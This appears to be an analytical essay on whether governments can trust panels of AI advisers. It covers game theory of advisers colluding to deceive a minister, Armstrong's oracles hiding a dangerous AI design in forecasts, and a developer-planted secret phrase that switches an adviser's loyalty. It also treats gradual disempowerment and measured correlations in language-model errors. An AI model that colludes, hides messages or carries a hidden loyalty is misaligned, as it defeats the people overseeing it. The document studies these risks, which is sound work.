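If A and B deceive the minister together and then toss a coin for control, each has an expected payoff of 0.5. If either exposes the plot, both get nothing. Adviser A would therefore prefer even a 1% chance of control to exposing the plot. The game would be constant-sum if each adviser valued human control at 0.5, halfway between winning and losing to its rival, because the coin toss would then offer no improvement. Two systems with unrelated goals have no particular reason to value human control that way.

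The objector answered that people are a third player, so A might just as well side with the ministry against B. The table leaves out this option, on the assumption that people have nothing to offer. If the ministry could give A something worth 0.6 for exposing the plot, A would do better to expose it. But the ministry would have to know what A wants, and A would have to trust the ministry to keep its promise.

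Yudkowsky allows that an adviser might have a reason not to side with another if their goals were exact opposites, but he doubts that anyone can set the goals of a trained neural network so precisely. The objector thought this was easy because a minus sign reverses a mathematical goal. That works for a goal that somebody has written down, such as the score in Hudson's joint scoring, but not for one that a network has acquired in training and that nobody has located.

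### Copies that choose alike

Extra advisers make a plot harder to sustain only if they decide separately whether to expose it, and copies of one model may not. If each of twenty advisers exposes a plot with probability p, the chance that nobody does depends on how many separate choices the panel really makes:

| Panel of twenty advisers | p = 0.05 | p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| All choose independently | 0.36 | 0.01 |
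| Five copies each of four models | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Twenty copies of one model | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The second and third rows assume that copies always choose alike.

A weaker link between advisers also matters. Suppose p is 0.2 and the advisers usually choose independently, but one time in ten something in the question leads them all to make the same choice. The chance of silence rises from about 1% to 9%, and adding more advisers cannot bring it below 8%. Once a panel is fairly large, a ministry therefore gains more by making its advisers less alike than by adding to them.

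Bengio and colleagues single out collusion between copies of one system, or between a system and its improved versions, because such systems would probably share goals. Drexler agrees that people should often treat several copies as one source of information, but he thinks people can still make it harder for the copies to coordinate. They can deny the copies a communication channel, which the copies need to use new information that only some of them have, and a shared clock, which they need to time their actions together. Officials can also save an adviser's state and rerun it many times with small changes to look for inconsistent answers.

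### Armstrong's two oracles

Advisers that aren't copies might still make the same choices if each can work out how the other reasons. This depends partly on how they make decisions. An adviser that follows causal decision theory judges an action only by its effects. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* describes causal oracles this way. Functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Nate Soares, treats a choice as the output of a decision procedure. An adviser that follows it considers what would happen if that procedure gave the same output everywhere it runs, including in another system's prediction of it.

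Suppose two copies of an adviser sit in separate rooms, and each can earn a small reward by exposing the other. If they follow causal decision theory, each takes the reward, since its own choice can't affect what happens in the other room. If they follow functional decision theory, each reasons that its copy will do whatever it does, and both stay silent. Oesterheld examines the older idea of "superrationality", that an agent should cooperate with a sufficiently similar opponent because this makes the opponent's cooperation more likely. Philosophers dispute such reasoning, and *On Functional Decision Theory*, a referee's report from 2018, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory is wrong. A ministry's more practical concern is whether its advisers reason this way, correctly or not.

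Stuart Armstrong used this kind of reasoning to find a flaw in the counterfactual oracle, which is rewarded only when its answer stays hidden. The flaw is that two such oracles might gain from manipulating their readers, even though a single oracle has nothing to gain from it.

Suppose the ministry asks oracle A about power cuts and oracle B about fuel prices. It hides each answer with 1% probability, independently of the other. Each oracle can give an honest forecast or a dishonest one that conceals the design of a dangerous AI, perhaps in the last few decimal places. Armstrong assumes that people who read the dishonest forecast end up building that AI, which then arranges events so that the other oracle's dishonest forecast comes true.

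With illustrative rewards, an honest forecast earns 6 out of 10 because the world is hard to predict, and a dishonest one earns 10 if the dangerous AI makes it come true and 0 otherwise. An honest forecast earns nothing in a world that the AI has rearranged. When its own answer stays hidden, oracle A can expect:

| | B is honest | B is dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| A is honest | 6 | 0.06 |
| A is dishonest | 0 | 9.9 |

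The 9.9 is a reward of 10 multiplied by the 99% chance that people read B's message. Oracle B faces the same figures. Each oracle can help the other while giving up almost none of its own reward, because a dishonest message causes harm only when people read it, and the sender earns nothing in those cases anyway. People would read both messages about 98% of the time.

Two functional oracles that know each other's code can see that both would do better by lying. Armstrong expects two causal oracles to stay honest. In the table, however, lying is also the best response to lying, so two causal oracles that each expected the other to lie would both lie. A functional oracle, B, can exploit this by committing itself to lying. If a causal oracle, A, can foresee that, it gets 9.9 by lying and 0.06 by staying honest. A government that made its own oracle causal would therefore still be exposed to a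 functional oracle run by somebody else.

A reader of Armstrong's argument suggested that the oracles may not even need to reason about a deal. One oracle might forecast share prices and another crop yields, each by simulating a world in which it is switched off. The first simulates a world where the second's forecasts have led people to build a dangerous AI, which now controls share prices. The second simulates a world where the first's forecasts have done the same, and the AI controls crop yields. Each forecast is accurate for the world its oracle simulates, and together the forecasts lead people to build the dangerous AI.

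### Armstrong's repair

If one government runs both oracles, it can use the same random draw to hide both answers or neither. Oracle A then gets a reward only when nobody has read either answer, so it gets 6 for honesty and 0 for lying. This doesn't work for an oracle in another country or company.

For that case, Armstrong proposed in December 2019 that an oracle should combine the two decision theories. Oracle A first supposes that it and all its copies and simulations give a harmless default answer, such as a blank page. It then works out that B's best response is to be honest, because a blank page can't create an AI that rewards B for lying. A then treats B's honesty as fixed and chooses its own answer by causal reasoning, which makes honesty best for A too.

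Armstrong acknowledges weaknesses in the repair. If B can convince A that B will lie no matter what, A's best response is again to lie, so the repair works only if A recognises the commitment as a bluff. B's designers could also have built it to lie for this purpose. The rule also gives A a slightly false picture of the world, because B may respond to A's real answer rather than to the blank page. An oracle able to redesign itself would have a reason to drop the rule, so its operators would have to keep the rule in place.

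Panel advisers affect the same world, which also makes deals between them harder to prevent. *"Fully" acausal trade* distinguishes a system's copy in the next room, which the system will interact with after both have decided, from a copy in another universe, which it will never interact with. A simpler way of preventing deals works only for the distant copy.

Even causal oracles that choose from short lists of answers can build up a dangerous message piece by piece if each sees the previous one's answer. Armstrong considers such oracles safe if they are causal, answer at the same time and work in isolation. This supports collecting sealed answers from the whole panel at once.

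His problem depends on strong assumptions. The oracles have to understand each other's reasoning in detail, and be able to design a dangerous AI and fit the design into a forecast that people will act on. The example still shows that keeping oracles separate doesn't alone guarantee that they choose independently, and that adding a second oracle can make a safe one dangerous.

### Minds with goals and systems that do tasks

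Drexler objects to Yudkowsky's picture of the advisers as minds that want things. He regards intelligence as a property, like the ability to solve problems or make predictions, that a system can have without aims of its own. In 2022 his main example was the large language model, which learns to predict text. Such a model can write the part of a scheming politician just as a physics program can simulate a storm. If an adviser works like this, it has no stake in the grid decision and nothing to gain from a deal with the other advisers.

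Bengio and colleagues are less reassured by training on human text. People have goals and sometimes deceive others to reach them, so a model that learns to continue human writing may also learn to act on such goals. Developers usually then reward the model for answers that people approve of, which gives it a further incentive to please or mislead them. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* discussed incidents in September 2026 in which AI agents had coordinated towards goals that nobody had specified. Drexler's distinction therefore describes a kind of system that people could build, but a ministry can't assume that its suppliers have built one.

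Yudkowsky and Drexler also disagreed about what would count as an answer. Yudkowsky conceded that some possible group of twenty very intelligent systems would contain a defector, but he was asking which systems current training methods are likely to produce. Another participant argued similarly that copies will probably collude and that nobody yet knows how to prevent it. Drexler replied that this shows only that some arrangements fail. He agreed that researchers have to weigh such probabilities when deciding what to work on, but he saw panels as an addition to research on trustworthy individual systems.

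Yudkowsky and Drexler also differed over what weaker advisers could achieve. Yudkowsky asked how systems too weak to collude would stop a stronger one that somebody else builds six months later. Drexler answered that the weaker systems could excel at limited tasks in engineering, planning and adversarial testing. He argued that people could use them to build strong defences first, while humans still control most of the world's resources.

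A commenter on the open agency architecture, a related plan for dividing work among AI systems, found Drexler's case convincing for large, carefully designed panels. But for two unconstrained systems, as in a simple debate, the commenter agreed with Yudkowsky and expected the probability of collusion to approach certainty as the systems became more capable.

The same author prefers methods in which AI affects the speed of a calculation but not whether its result is correct. In a search for the cheapest safe schedule for power stations, for example, an AI can suggest which schedules to examine first, while an ordinary program checks every step. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't make the program accept a false result, so colluding systems have very little opportunity to do harm. These methods suit only questions that people can state mathematically, and the ministry still has to judge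 whether the mathematics describes the real grid.

Yudkowsky's case assumes that capable advisers will have goals beyond the question in front of them, and that they can predict each other well enough to rely on silence. Nobody has demonstrated either premise. Drexler's case depends on developers being able to build advisers that choose differently from one another, and on the ministry being able to confirm that they have.

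### One adviser instead of a panel

Yudkowsky thought a single narrow system would be safer than a panel, although he expected both to fail. His example was a system that would design molecular machinery and have no reason to think about AI, its programmers or any other mind. If it began to, an alarm would go off and people would abandon the whole line of research. He thought that deleting the suspicious train of thought and carrying on would be fatal, because a later one would escape detection.

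Yudkowsky also objected to panels because advisers that look for each other's lies have to become good at thinking about deception. A ministry that trains an adviser to expose plots also gives it much of the knowledge it would need to join one. But a system that never thinks about minds would be of limited use to the minister. It could calculate how much current a line can carry, but not predict how operators will behave in an emergency or how an attacker might mislead them. Another participant doubted that even the technologies Yudkowsky had in mind could be designed without knowledge of minds.

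Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, is working on a single adviser with much broader knowledge. The Scientist AI, which he and colleagues proposed in 2025, would develop theories to explain what it observes and use them to estimate the probability that a statement is true. LawZero, the organisation developing it, describes agency on its *Research* page as a combination of intelligence, goal-directedness and the means to act. It aims for high intelligence while limiting the other two.

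The design treats "an engineer wrote that the grid is safe" and "the grid is safe" as different statements. The system learns from the first as a fact about what someone wrote, and has to estimate the probability that the second is true. Its training never rewards it for how its answers affect the world. Before an answer is released, a separate program has the system estimate how likely the answer is to cause harm, and withholds it if releasing it would add too much risk compared with giving no answer.

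Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, give a mathematical argument for the safety of this design. They consider all the predictors that training might produce and group them by how far they are from the ideal one. Their main result is a limit:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. As a hypothetical example, if one predictor in a million were dangerous and training could make them at most 100 times as common, the limit would be one in 10,000.

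The argument for a small R resembles Drexler's argument about plots. Serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger on many separate questions in ways that fit together, which few predictors would do by chance. C should be small because training does not reward causing harm. But all the answers come from one network, so a single flaw could distort many of them, much as twenty copies can make the same choice. Bengio and colleagues allow for such accidental patterns in C and argue that their effect is small, but they have not measured it in a working system.

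The project was still at an early stage in 2026. Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic donors, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. The 2026 paper describes what the step separating claims from facts must achieve but gives no finished method. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that NVIDIA had donated computing resources that LawZero needed to train and evaluate core components at scale. The experiments to test the assumptions behind the safety argument were still proposals, according to LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026).

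Even if those experiments succeed, a ministry that relied on this adviser alone would have no protection against the adviser's honest mistakes, which the safety argument does not cover. If the data contain little about two major lines failing in a heatwave, the adviser may sincerely report a low risk, and the program that screens its answers will consult the same predictor and let the report through. The 2025 proposal suggests using a second instance of the Scientist AI as a check, but an instance with the same training would probably miss the same danger. A different adviser might notice it. However, the 2026 argument covers only one predictor and leaves open whether several would remain safe together, which Armstrong's oracles did not.

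## The case that relying on AI advice is itself the danger

Suppose the ministry solves all these problems, so that its five advisers on the power grid are honest, highly competent and unwilling to collude. Some researchers argue that relying on them would still be dangerous. People could slowly lose their influence over the government, citizens might have to live with decisions that nobody can explain, or whoever controls the advisers could come to control the ministry. Others answer that a government facing rapid change would do even worse without such advice.

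### When a government no longer needs people's judgment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose power to AI systems even if no system ever tries to take it. Governments serve people's interests partly because citizens can vote and protest, and partly because governments need workers to pay taxes, soldiers and police to keep order, and officials to apply the law. Even a dictator needs enough of these people to cooperate. The need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers gave many states a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

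Kulveit and colleagues compare the future they fear with states funded mainly by oil. Such a state needs less from its citizens, so it can ignore them more easily, and it can use its wealth to keep the elite and the army loyal. A state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies might behave the same way.

In this process, politicians would still pass the laws, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing law means. Checking the answers might require another AI system. Each step could bring benefits, such as better public services and less corruption, and a government that insisted on slower human judgment might fall behind other countries.

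Human skill can begin to decline before the advisers are good enough to replace it. Kulveit and colleagues expect people and companies to stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon take over. If students expect AI to do most power engineering, they will study something else, and the ministry may run short of engineers while it still needs them to supervise the panel.

Other institutions might not correct the problem. If AI takes people's jobs and the state supports them with money from AI companies, people come to depend on the state while it stops depending on their taxes. Similarly, a parliament could review the ministry's reliance on its panel, but it would be under the same pressure to give the review to AI advisers.

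This argument is weaker against a panel than against AI in general. The comparison with oil states concerns money and force, but a panel of advisers reduces only the government's need for expert judgment, not its need for taxpayers or police. Kulveit and colleagues say that the importance of depending on people is hard to recognise because nobody has seen a society without it. For the same reason, no historical case shows what happens when a government stops needing human judgment. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, notes that they also assume uninterrupted AI progress. If progress stopped while the advisers still needed expert supervision, the ministry would have a strong reason to keep training engineers.

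Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's role in policymaking and requiring human oversight of critical decisions. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because the more burdensome a limit is, the stronger the incentive to evade it. The ministry could preserve some of its engineers' skill by having them judge some cases each year before they see the panel's advice.

### Whether people can accept decisions they cannot follow

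A government might keep its experts and still make decisions that citizens have no good reason to accept. Rost (2026) examines this problem in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* through the case of an AI system far more capable than any person. The system has binding authority over one limited area, such as checking that countries comply with a treaty, and is at least trying to do its job. Rost sets six conditions for acceptable authority, and an arrangement that fails any one of them is inadequate.

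| Condition | What it requires | What a very large gap in ability does |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the reasons for decisions | Defeats it; a solution needs new political theory |
| Accountability | The institution explains itself and faces consequences for failure | Undermines it, though better technical tools may help |
| Corrigibility | People can correct the institution or shut it down | Leaves it unsolved, pending technical progress |
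| Non-domination | People can contest and restrain the institution | Defeats it; a solution needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | The institution handles only what lower levels of government cannot | Erodes the limits, though better institutional design may help |
| Resilience | Government keeps working if the institution fails | Creates a single point of failure, though better institutional design may help |

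Existing institutions meet these conditions, though imperfectly, because the people who govern and the people they govern think in broadly similar ways, which Rost calls "cognitive comparability". A judge's 200-page opinion may be hard to read, but a diligent citizen could follow it.

Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot see from reasoning that they could not follow even if they saw all of it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, although its developer kept the method secret. Publishing the method would have fixed that problem, but it would not help if an AI adviser's analysis of the grid contained steps that no engineer could understand. The philosopher John Rawls held that a state may use its power only on grounds that citizens can assess, and the ministry would have none to offer.

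The minister could instead judge the panel by its record, as people judge a central bank by inflation. Rost considers this the most promising route to legitimacy but expects it to get harder as the gap in ability between AI and people grows. A very capable system changes the conditions people would judge it by, and may understand the measures of success better than its judges. A good record would be less reassuring, for example, if the panel had advised the ministry on which power failures to count.

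The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if someone has the power to interfere in their lives without effective control, even if that power is never used. The usual remedy is to reform an institution or replace its officials, but neither works if the power comes from superior ability.

Rost also expects the safeguards to fail together. A central bank may explain its reasoning badly, but its leaders still have to answer questions in the legislature, and the government can replace them. All of these safeguards depend on overseers who can judge the bank's performance for themselves, so they all weaken when overseers lose that ability.

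A panel differs from Rost's example because it has several members and only gives advice. Rost accepts that several systems with different aims could check each other, which would help with resilience and non-domination in particular. But five analyses that nobody can follow explain no more to citizens than one would. As for advice, the Wisconsin court said that COMPAS could inform a sentence but not determine it. Rost thinks this distinction holds as long as judges can still form their own view, and leaves open whether it would hold if the gap between system and judge were much larger.

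In the grid case, the distinction depends on whether the minister can give citizens a reason they can examine, such as "The panel found a relay that overheats, and our engineers reproduced the fault," rather than just "The panel advised against it."

One objection to Rost's test is that it is circular, because a system defined as beyond human understanding is bound to fail a test that requires understanding. Rost replies that the conditions are not rigged, since existing institutions get mixed results on them. That defends the conditions, but the verdict on legitimacy still follows closely from the definition. Rost concedes that better tools could solve the problem if the reasoning is hidden rather than beyond human understanding. Nobody yet knows which kind of reasoning future advisers will use.

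One of Rost's warnings, that an AI system's remit may grow, applies to any kind of advice. A legislature that sees good results may hand over more subjects, a crisis may push a system beyond its remit, and neighbouring subjects are hard to separate. A panel that advises well on electricity will soon receive questions about gas and water.

### Who controls the advisers

An AI adviser can also serve a harmful purpose while being honest with its user. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that a perfectly obedient AI system would be catastrophic in the hands of a leader planning a coup. Governments now depend on officials and soldiers who can refuse unlawful orders or carry them out slowly. In 2024, for example, several South Korean commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

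The danger is greatest with AI systems that carry out orders, but AI advisers could also make it easier to abuse power. A minister who wanted to cut off electricity to opposition districts would need engineers to plan it and lawyers to defend it, and any of them could refuse or talk to the press. An obedient panel could do the planning and the legal drafting without them.

The companies that build the advisers could gain influence too. In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman imagined a government asking ChatGPT how to regulate its maker, OpenAI, and receiving advice that suited the company. Goldhaber warns that AI companies have an incentive to make their advisers play down catastrophic risks.

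Officials who configure a panel choose its suppliers, write its standing instructions and select the documents it reads. According to Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), officials choose human advisers largely based on acquaintance, loyalty and ideology. They could likewise pick AI advisers that confirm what they already believe. Buying from five suppliers gives little protection against this, because one official can give all five advisers the same slanted instructions.

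Hidden loyalties are harder to find. A developer could train an adviser to behave normally until it receives a secret phrase, and then to serve somebody else. Ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal this, because the testers don't know the phrase. Shulman points out that governments cannot find every deliberate flaw even in ordinary software, and that the source code and a full record of its development may not be enough to find them all. In his example, a contractor gives a code word and the US military's AI systems start working for the contractor.

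A panel offers some protection here if five suppliers build its advisers separately, because someone who wants a dangerous connection approved must compromise several of them. But if all five started from the same model, a hidden loyalty in that model could affect every adviser on the panel.

Forethought proposes that governments log their use of AI, automatically refer suspicious activity to courts or legislative committees, and protect officials who report abuse. AI systems leave written records, so auditors could in principle examine their work more closely than that of human officials. A log would expose a minister who asked how to cut off opposition districts, but it would be less likely to expose a bias from training, because the biased advice would look ordinary. Forethought also acknowledges that some rules would slow the adoption of AI, which could leave a democracy weaker against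 foreign competitors.

### The risk of deciding without AI advice

That concession leads to the opposing case, that refusing AI advice is also dangerous. Forethought estimates that the total thinking done by AI systems is growing more than 500 times as fast as that done by people. Once AI systems can do as much research as humans, Forethought expects a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but leaders would not think any faster. If the century after 1925 had happened ten times as fast, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that having to decide within 24 hours would probably have led to a much riskier course.

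AI advisers could help leaders in such conditions by forecasting the effects of a policy, checking arguments or finding terms that rival countries could accept. But a government cannot start using them on the day of the crisis, because changing procurement rules, training staff and learning which advice to trust all take time. Forethought noted in 2025 that US and British civil servants working on sensitive subjects could not easily use the most powerful public models.

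Vaintrob (2025) argues in *The AI Adoption Gap* that a US government that falls behind the private sector will respond badly to dangers created by AI, and that democratic oversight will fail to keep up with the groups it is meant to restrain. Federal adoption had accelerated by April 2026, but Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found it concentrated in a few large agencies. A minister who refused AI advice about the grid would still have to deal with a company that used AI to prepare its application.

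Shulman illustrates the benefits with COVID-19, which he says did more than $10 trillion of damage. Good forecasts could have justified spending far more on prevention. An AI adviser might have persuaded local officials in Wuhan to report the outbreak early, because following its advice would have protected them from blame. In the United States, it could have warned political leaders that the public health agency was stopping others from testing while its own test was failing. It could also have shown that spending much more on vaccine production would pay for itself many times over.

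The interviewer objected that some political questions may be unanswerable however intelligent the adviser, and that many people would not trust the answers anyway. Shulman replied that better answers are possible, since some people already forecast much better than others, and that leaders would not need to convince everyone because they have their own reasons to want policies that work. The example still relies on hindsight, because it assumes that the advisers would have been right at the time and that officials would have listened.

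It also shows how useful advice can turn into delegation. Shulman expects politicians to cite the advice to deflect blame, and voters to punish those who ignored it when things go wrong. Both effects would have encouraged faster vaccine production, but they would also make it risky for a minister to overrule the panel, even with good reason. Time pressure also makes it harder to overrule the panel, because a minister with 20 minutes cannot examine five opinions in detail. Forethought accepts that human thinking would remain a bottleneck and lists the gradual transfer of influence to AI among the dangers ahead.

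Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* proposes software that produces scenarios of the future on request. A reader who has worked in scenario planning replied that much of the value of scenario planning comes from gathering people in a room to think about the future. If software did the work, leaders could lose the skill and consider only the options it gave them. This is a milder danger, and the ministry could reduce it by holding its own discussion before consulting the panel.

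Goldhaber sees the greatest benefit in coordination. Governments racing to build more capable AI might each consider sabotage for fear that a rival will gain a decisive advantage. If they all had advisers they trusted, they could understand the same dangers, know that the others understood them too, and agree on ways to verify restraint. This works only if nobody builds the advisers to reach a particular conclusion, because governments would have no reason to trust advisers built that way. Goldhaber also admits that the advisers might reinforce what each user already believes, or begin to lead towards the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

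### Advisers for rival parties

Shulman proposes a way for people who distrust each other to trust AI advice. Each party trains its own adviser, or has people it trusts audit one, and all the parties rely on what the advisers agree on. He compares this to geology, where scientists from different religions reach the same conclusions about the age of the dinosaurs, and their agreement is evidence even for people who cannot follow the science. Similarly, conservative voters might accept an unwelcome answer from an adviser that conservatives had built.

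A calculation with invented figures shows why this could work. Suppose the governing party wants the company's model connected to the grid and the opposition does not, and each party's adviser leans towards its own side:

| | Governing party's adviser approves | Opposition's adviser approves |
|---|---|---|
| The connection is safe | 95% of the time | 60% of the time |
| The connection is dangerous | 60% of the time | 5% of the time |

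A citizen who starts out thinking safety and danger equally likely should raise the probability of safety to only about 61% if the governing party's adviser approves. If the opposing party's adviser also approves, and the two advisers' errors are independent, the probability rises to 95%. Most of the increase comes from the second adviser, whose party wanted the opposite answer. A panel of five advisers all chosen by the governing party would not provide this evidence.

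The proposal is demanding because the advisers have to aim at accuracy even when the truth hurts the party that supplied them. Shulman suggests training them on forecasts that developers can score, for example by asking a model with data up to 2021 to predict what happened in 2022. This works best where there are many separate outcomes. The ministry may have records of thousands of transformer failures but only a few national blackouts. Large events also affect one another, so a model that has learned from one already has some information about the others.

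Each party also has to confirm that its adviser is reporting its real conclusions. Shulman hopes researchers will learn to identify what a neural network treats as true by looking inside it. Until they can, each party has to rely on its own people taking part in the training or the audit, and those people could miss a hidden loyalty in the adviser.

The parties themselves have to want accurate advice. Few people would buy a service that openly promised to lie to them, but many choose news that confirms their opinions. Shulman worries that a party or a religious movement could ask for an adviser that protects its beliefs and call this good values. He still expects AI to improve public understanding overall. The scheme doesn't need everyone to take part, since he thinks even 5% of voters following honest advice could have an enormous political effect.

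Shulman thinks the hardest period is the early one, when one company or country is well ahead. The weaker side cannot build an adviser of equal ability, and the leader may refuse to hand over its model because its bargaining power comes from the model. The weaker side could instead have its own adviser cross-examine the stronger one. Checking an argument is often easier than finding it, so strict rules about evidence and consistency might force the stronger adviser to reveal the truth. Shulman expects this to narrow the gap but not close it.

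Rival advisers make capture harder, because no single party controls all the advice. They do little to stop gradual disempowerment, since every party would depend on AI. They also offer little protection against honest mistakes that the advisers share. Suppose that whenever the opposition's adviser wrongly approves a dangerous connection, the governing party's adviser also misses the danger. A connection that both approve is then about 92% likely to be safe, which is no better than if the opposition's adviser had approved it and no one had consulted the other.

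## Do different AI systems make different mistakes?

A citizen learns much more from the advisers of two rival parties than from those of one, provided the two groups tend to be wrong on different questions. Any panel depends on the same condition, which mathematicians have understood since the eighteenth century. Researchers have recently begun to measure how far AI systems meet it.

### Condorcet's theorem and the five advisers

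In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published his jury theorem, which concerns a group voting on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. If the voters are equally accurate, right more than half the time and statistically independent of one another, a majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its accuracy rises towards certainty as the group grows. Neither result is guaranteed if the voters are not independent.

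Suppose each of the minister's five advisers is right on 80% of yes-or-no questions about the grid. (The figures in this example are illustrative.) If their errors are independent, the chance that at least three are right is

10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.94

All five are right with probability 0.328 and all five wrong with probability 0.00032, so a unanimous answer is wrong about one time in 1,000.

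Now suppose that in 39% of cases the five advisers share one draw, so they are either all right or all wrong. This might happen when the answer depends on a danger that the engineering literature describes badly. In the other 61% of cases, their errors are independent, as before.

| | Always independent | One shared draw in 39% of cases |
|---|---|---|
| A single adviser is right | 80% | 80% |
| The majority is right | 94% | 89% |
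| All five agree | 33% | 59% |
| A unanimous answer is wrong | 0.1% | 13% |

The majority's accuracy falls by only about five percentage points. The minister sees the advisers agree more often, but their unanimity loses most of its value as evidence. Even a panel of thousands would be right only about 92% of the time, because adding advisers doesn't remove the shared draws.

Statisticians measure the overlap between two advisers' errors with a correlation, φ. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances that each is wrong, then

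φ = (P(both wrong) − p₁p₂) / √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the two advisers are wrong on exactly the same questions. In the second column of the table φ is 0.39, and any two advisers are wrong together on about 10% of questions instead of 4%. A formula from survey sampling turns the average φ across all pairs into an effective number of votes for a panel of k advisers:

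effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

This is the number of independent votes whose average would vary as much as the panel's average does. Five advisers with a φ of 0.39 are equivalent to about 1.95 independent votes. As the panel grows, this number rises toward a limit of 1/φ, here about 2.6.

Software engineers faced this problem decades ago. One proposal for making critical software safer was to have separate teams write the same program and use the output most versions agreed on. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that such versions would fail independently. They ran 27 programs, written separately by students at two universities to one specification, on a million test inputs. The programs rarely failed, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. The programmers had worked apart but still made mistakes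 on the same difficult cases.

### Nine models worth two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine language models from seven families, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The models were tested on 1,000 items from each of three datasets. In two of the datasets, each item is a pair of sentences, and the model has to say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, the model chooses the better of two explanations. A hundred people had already labelled each item, and the most common label counted as correct.

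| | Sentence pairs, first set | Sentence pairs, second set | Explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average φ | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Effective votes of the nine | 2.18 | 2.35 | 2.48 |
| Majority correct | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% |
| Best single model correct | 71.8% | 84.2% | 91.2% |
| Predicted majority if independent | 94.0% | 91.7% | 96.3% |

The panel matched its best member on the first set and did worse than its best member on the other two. On the first set, all nine models gave the same answer to 319 items, and 9.1% of those answers were wrong. If the models' errors were independent, the expected rate would be about 0.02%. Models tend to make errors together on harder items, but Kohli's prediction allowed for this, and differences in difficulty explained only about 7% of the shortfall.

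More sophisticated ways of counting votes did little to improve the panel's accuracy. On the first set, a standard method that infers each voter's reliability from patterns of agreement lowered accuracy to 70.7%, while weighting the models by their known accuracy raised it to 72.2%. Across all the tests, the methods that gave stable results closed at most 11% of the gap between the real panel and an independent one. Rewording the instructions barely changed the effective number of votes, and asking the models to reason step by step reduced it to 1.94.

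The nine models were worth only 2.67 votes even on sentences where at least 80% of the people had agreed, so the low figure isn't just a result of using the majority human label as the standard of truth for ambiguous sentences. However, finding the best single model requires an answer key. A ministry without one could pick the worst adviser by accident, and on the first set the worst model was right only 64% of the time. The panel protects the ministry against that mistake even if it adds little to the best adviser.

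### Which models share mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked for the causes of shared errors in more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, answered by 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen wrong answers at random. On another set, answered by 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Some of this agreement may come from the questions themselves, because a tempting wrong option can mislead models that have nothing else in common.

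Models from the same company shared wrong answers more often, by about two percentage points on the first set and seven on the second. Sharing an architecture added another eight points on the second set. The more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes matched, even if they came from different companies and had different designs.

The researchers also had 20 models rate job applicants, a task that relies more on judgment than a quiz does. They simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20% of applicants got no interviews, compared with fewer than 1% if the employers had ranked applicants at random.

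Later work also found that a supplier's name is a weak guide to which models make similar mistakes. In Kohli's panel, the two models with the most similar errors came from Anthropic and Google, with a φ of 0.60. Keeping only the most accurate model from each of the seven families reduced the effective votes to 1.93, a larger fall than losing two members would explain. A minister who chooses the five best advisers on the market may therefore get the ones whose remaining mistakes overlap most.

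### When every adviser is wrong

An average correlation can hide the failures that matter most. Consider two imaginary panels of three advisers, in which every adviser is wrong half the time and φ is zero for every pair:

| | Panel A | Panel B |
|---|---|---|
| Any given pair is wrong together | 25% | 25% |
| All three are wrong | 0% | 25% |
| The majority is wrong | 75% | 25% |

In panel A, either none or exactly two of the three advisers are wrong, while in panel B either one or all three are. The formula gives both panels three effective votes, but panel A's majority is wrong three times as often as panel B's.

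Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measures how often every model is wrong on the same question. This rate limits any method that ends by choosing one of the models' answers, because if all of them are wrong there is no right answer to choose. Chen gave 67 models from 21 providers a set of mathematics problems. All 67 failed on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% that a standard statistical model predicted from the correlations between pairs of language models. The estimate rests on only 17 such problems, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%.

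On questions of law, a majority vote of models fell well short of the accuracy that independent voters would have reached. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The best model answered 90.5% correctly, and a majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3%. The models' average accuracy was about 75%, and a majority of 15 independent voters with that accuracy would have been right on about 98% of the questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

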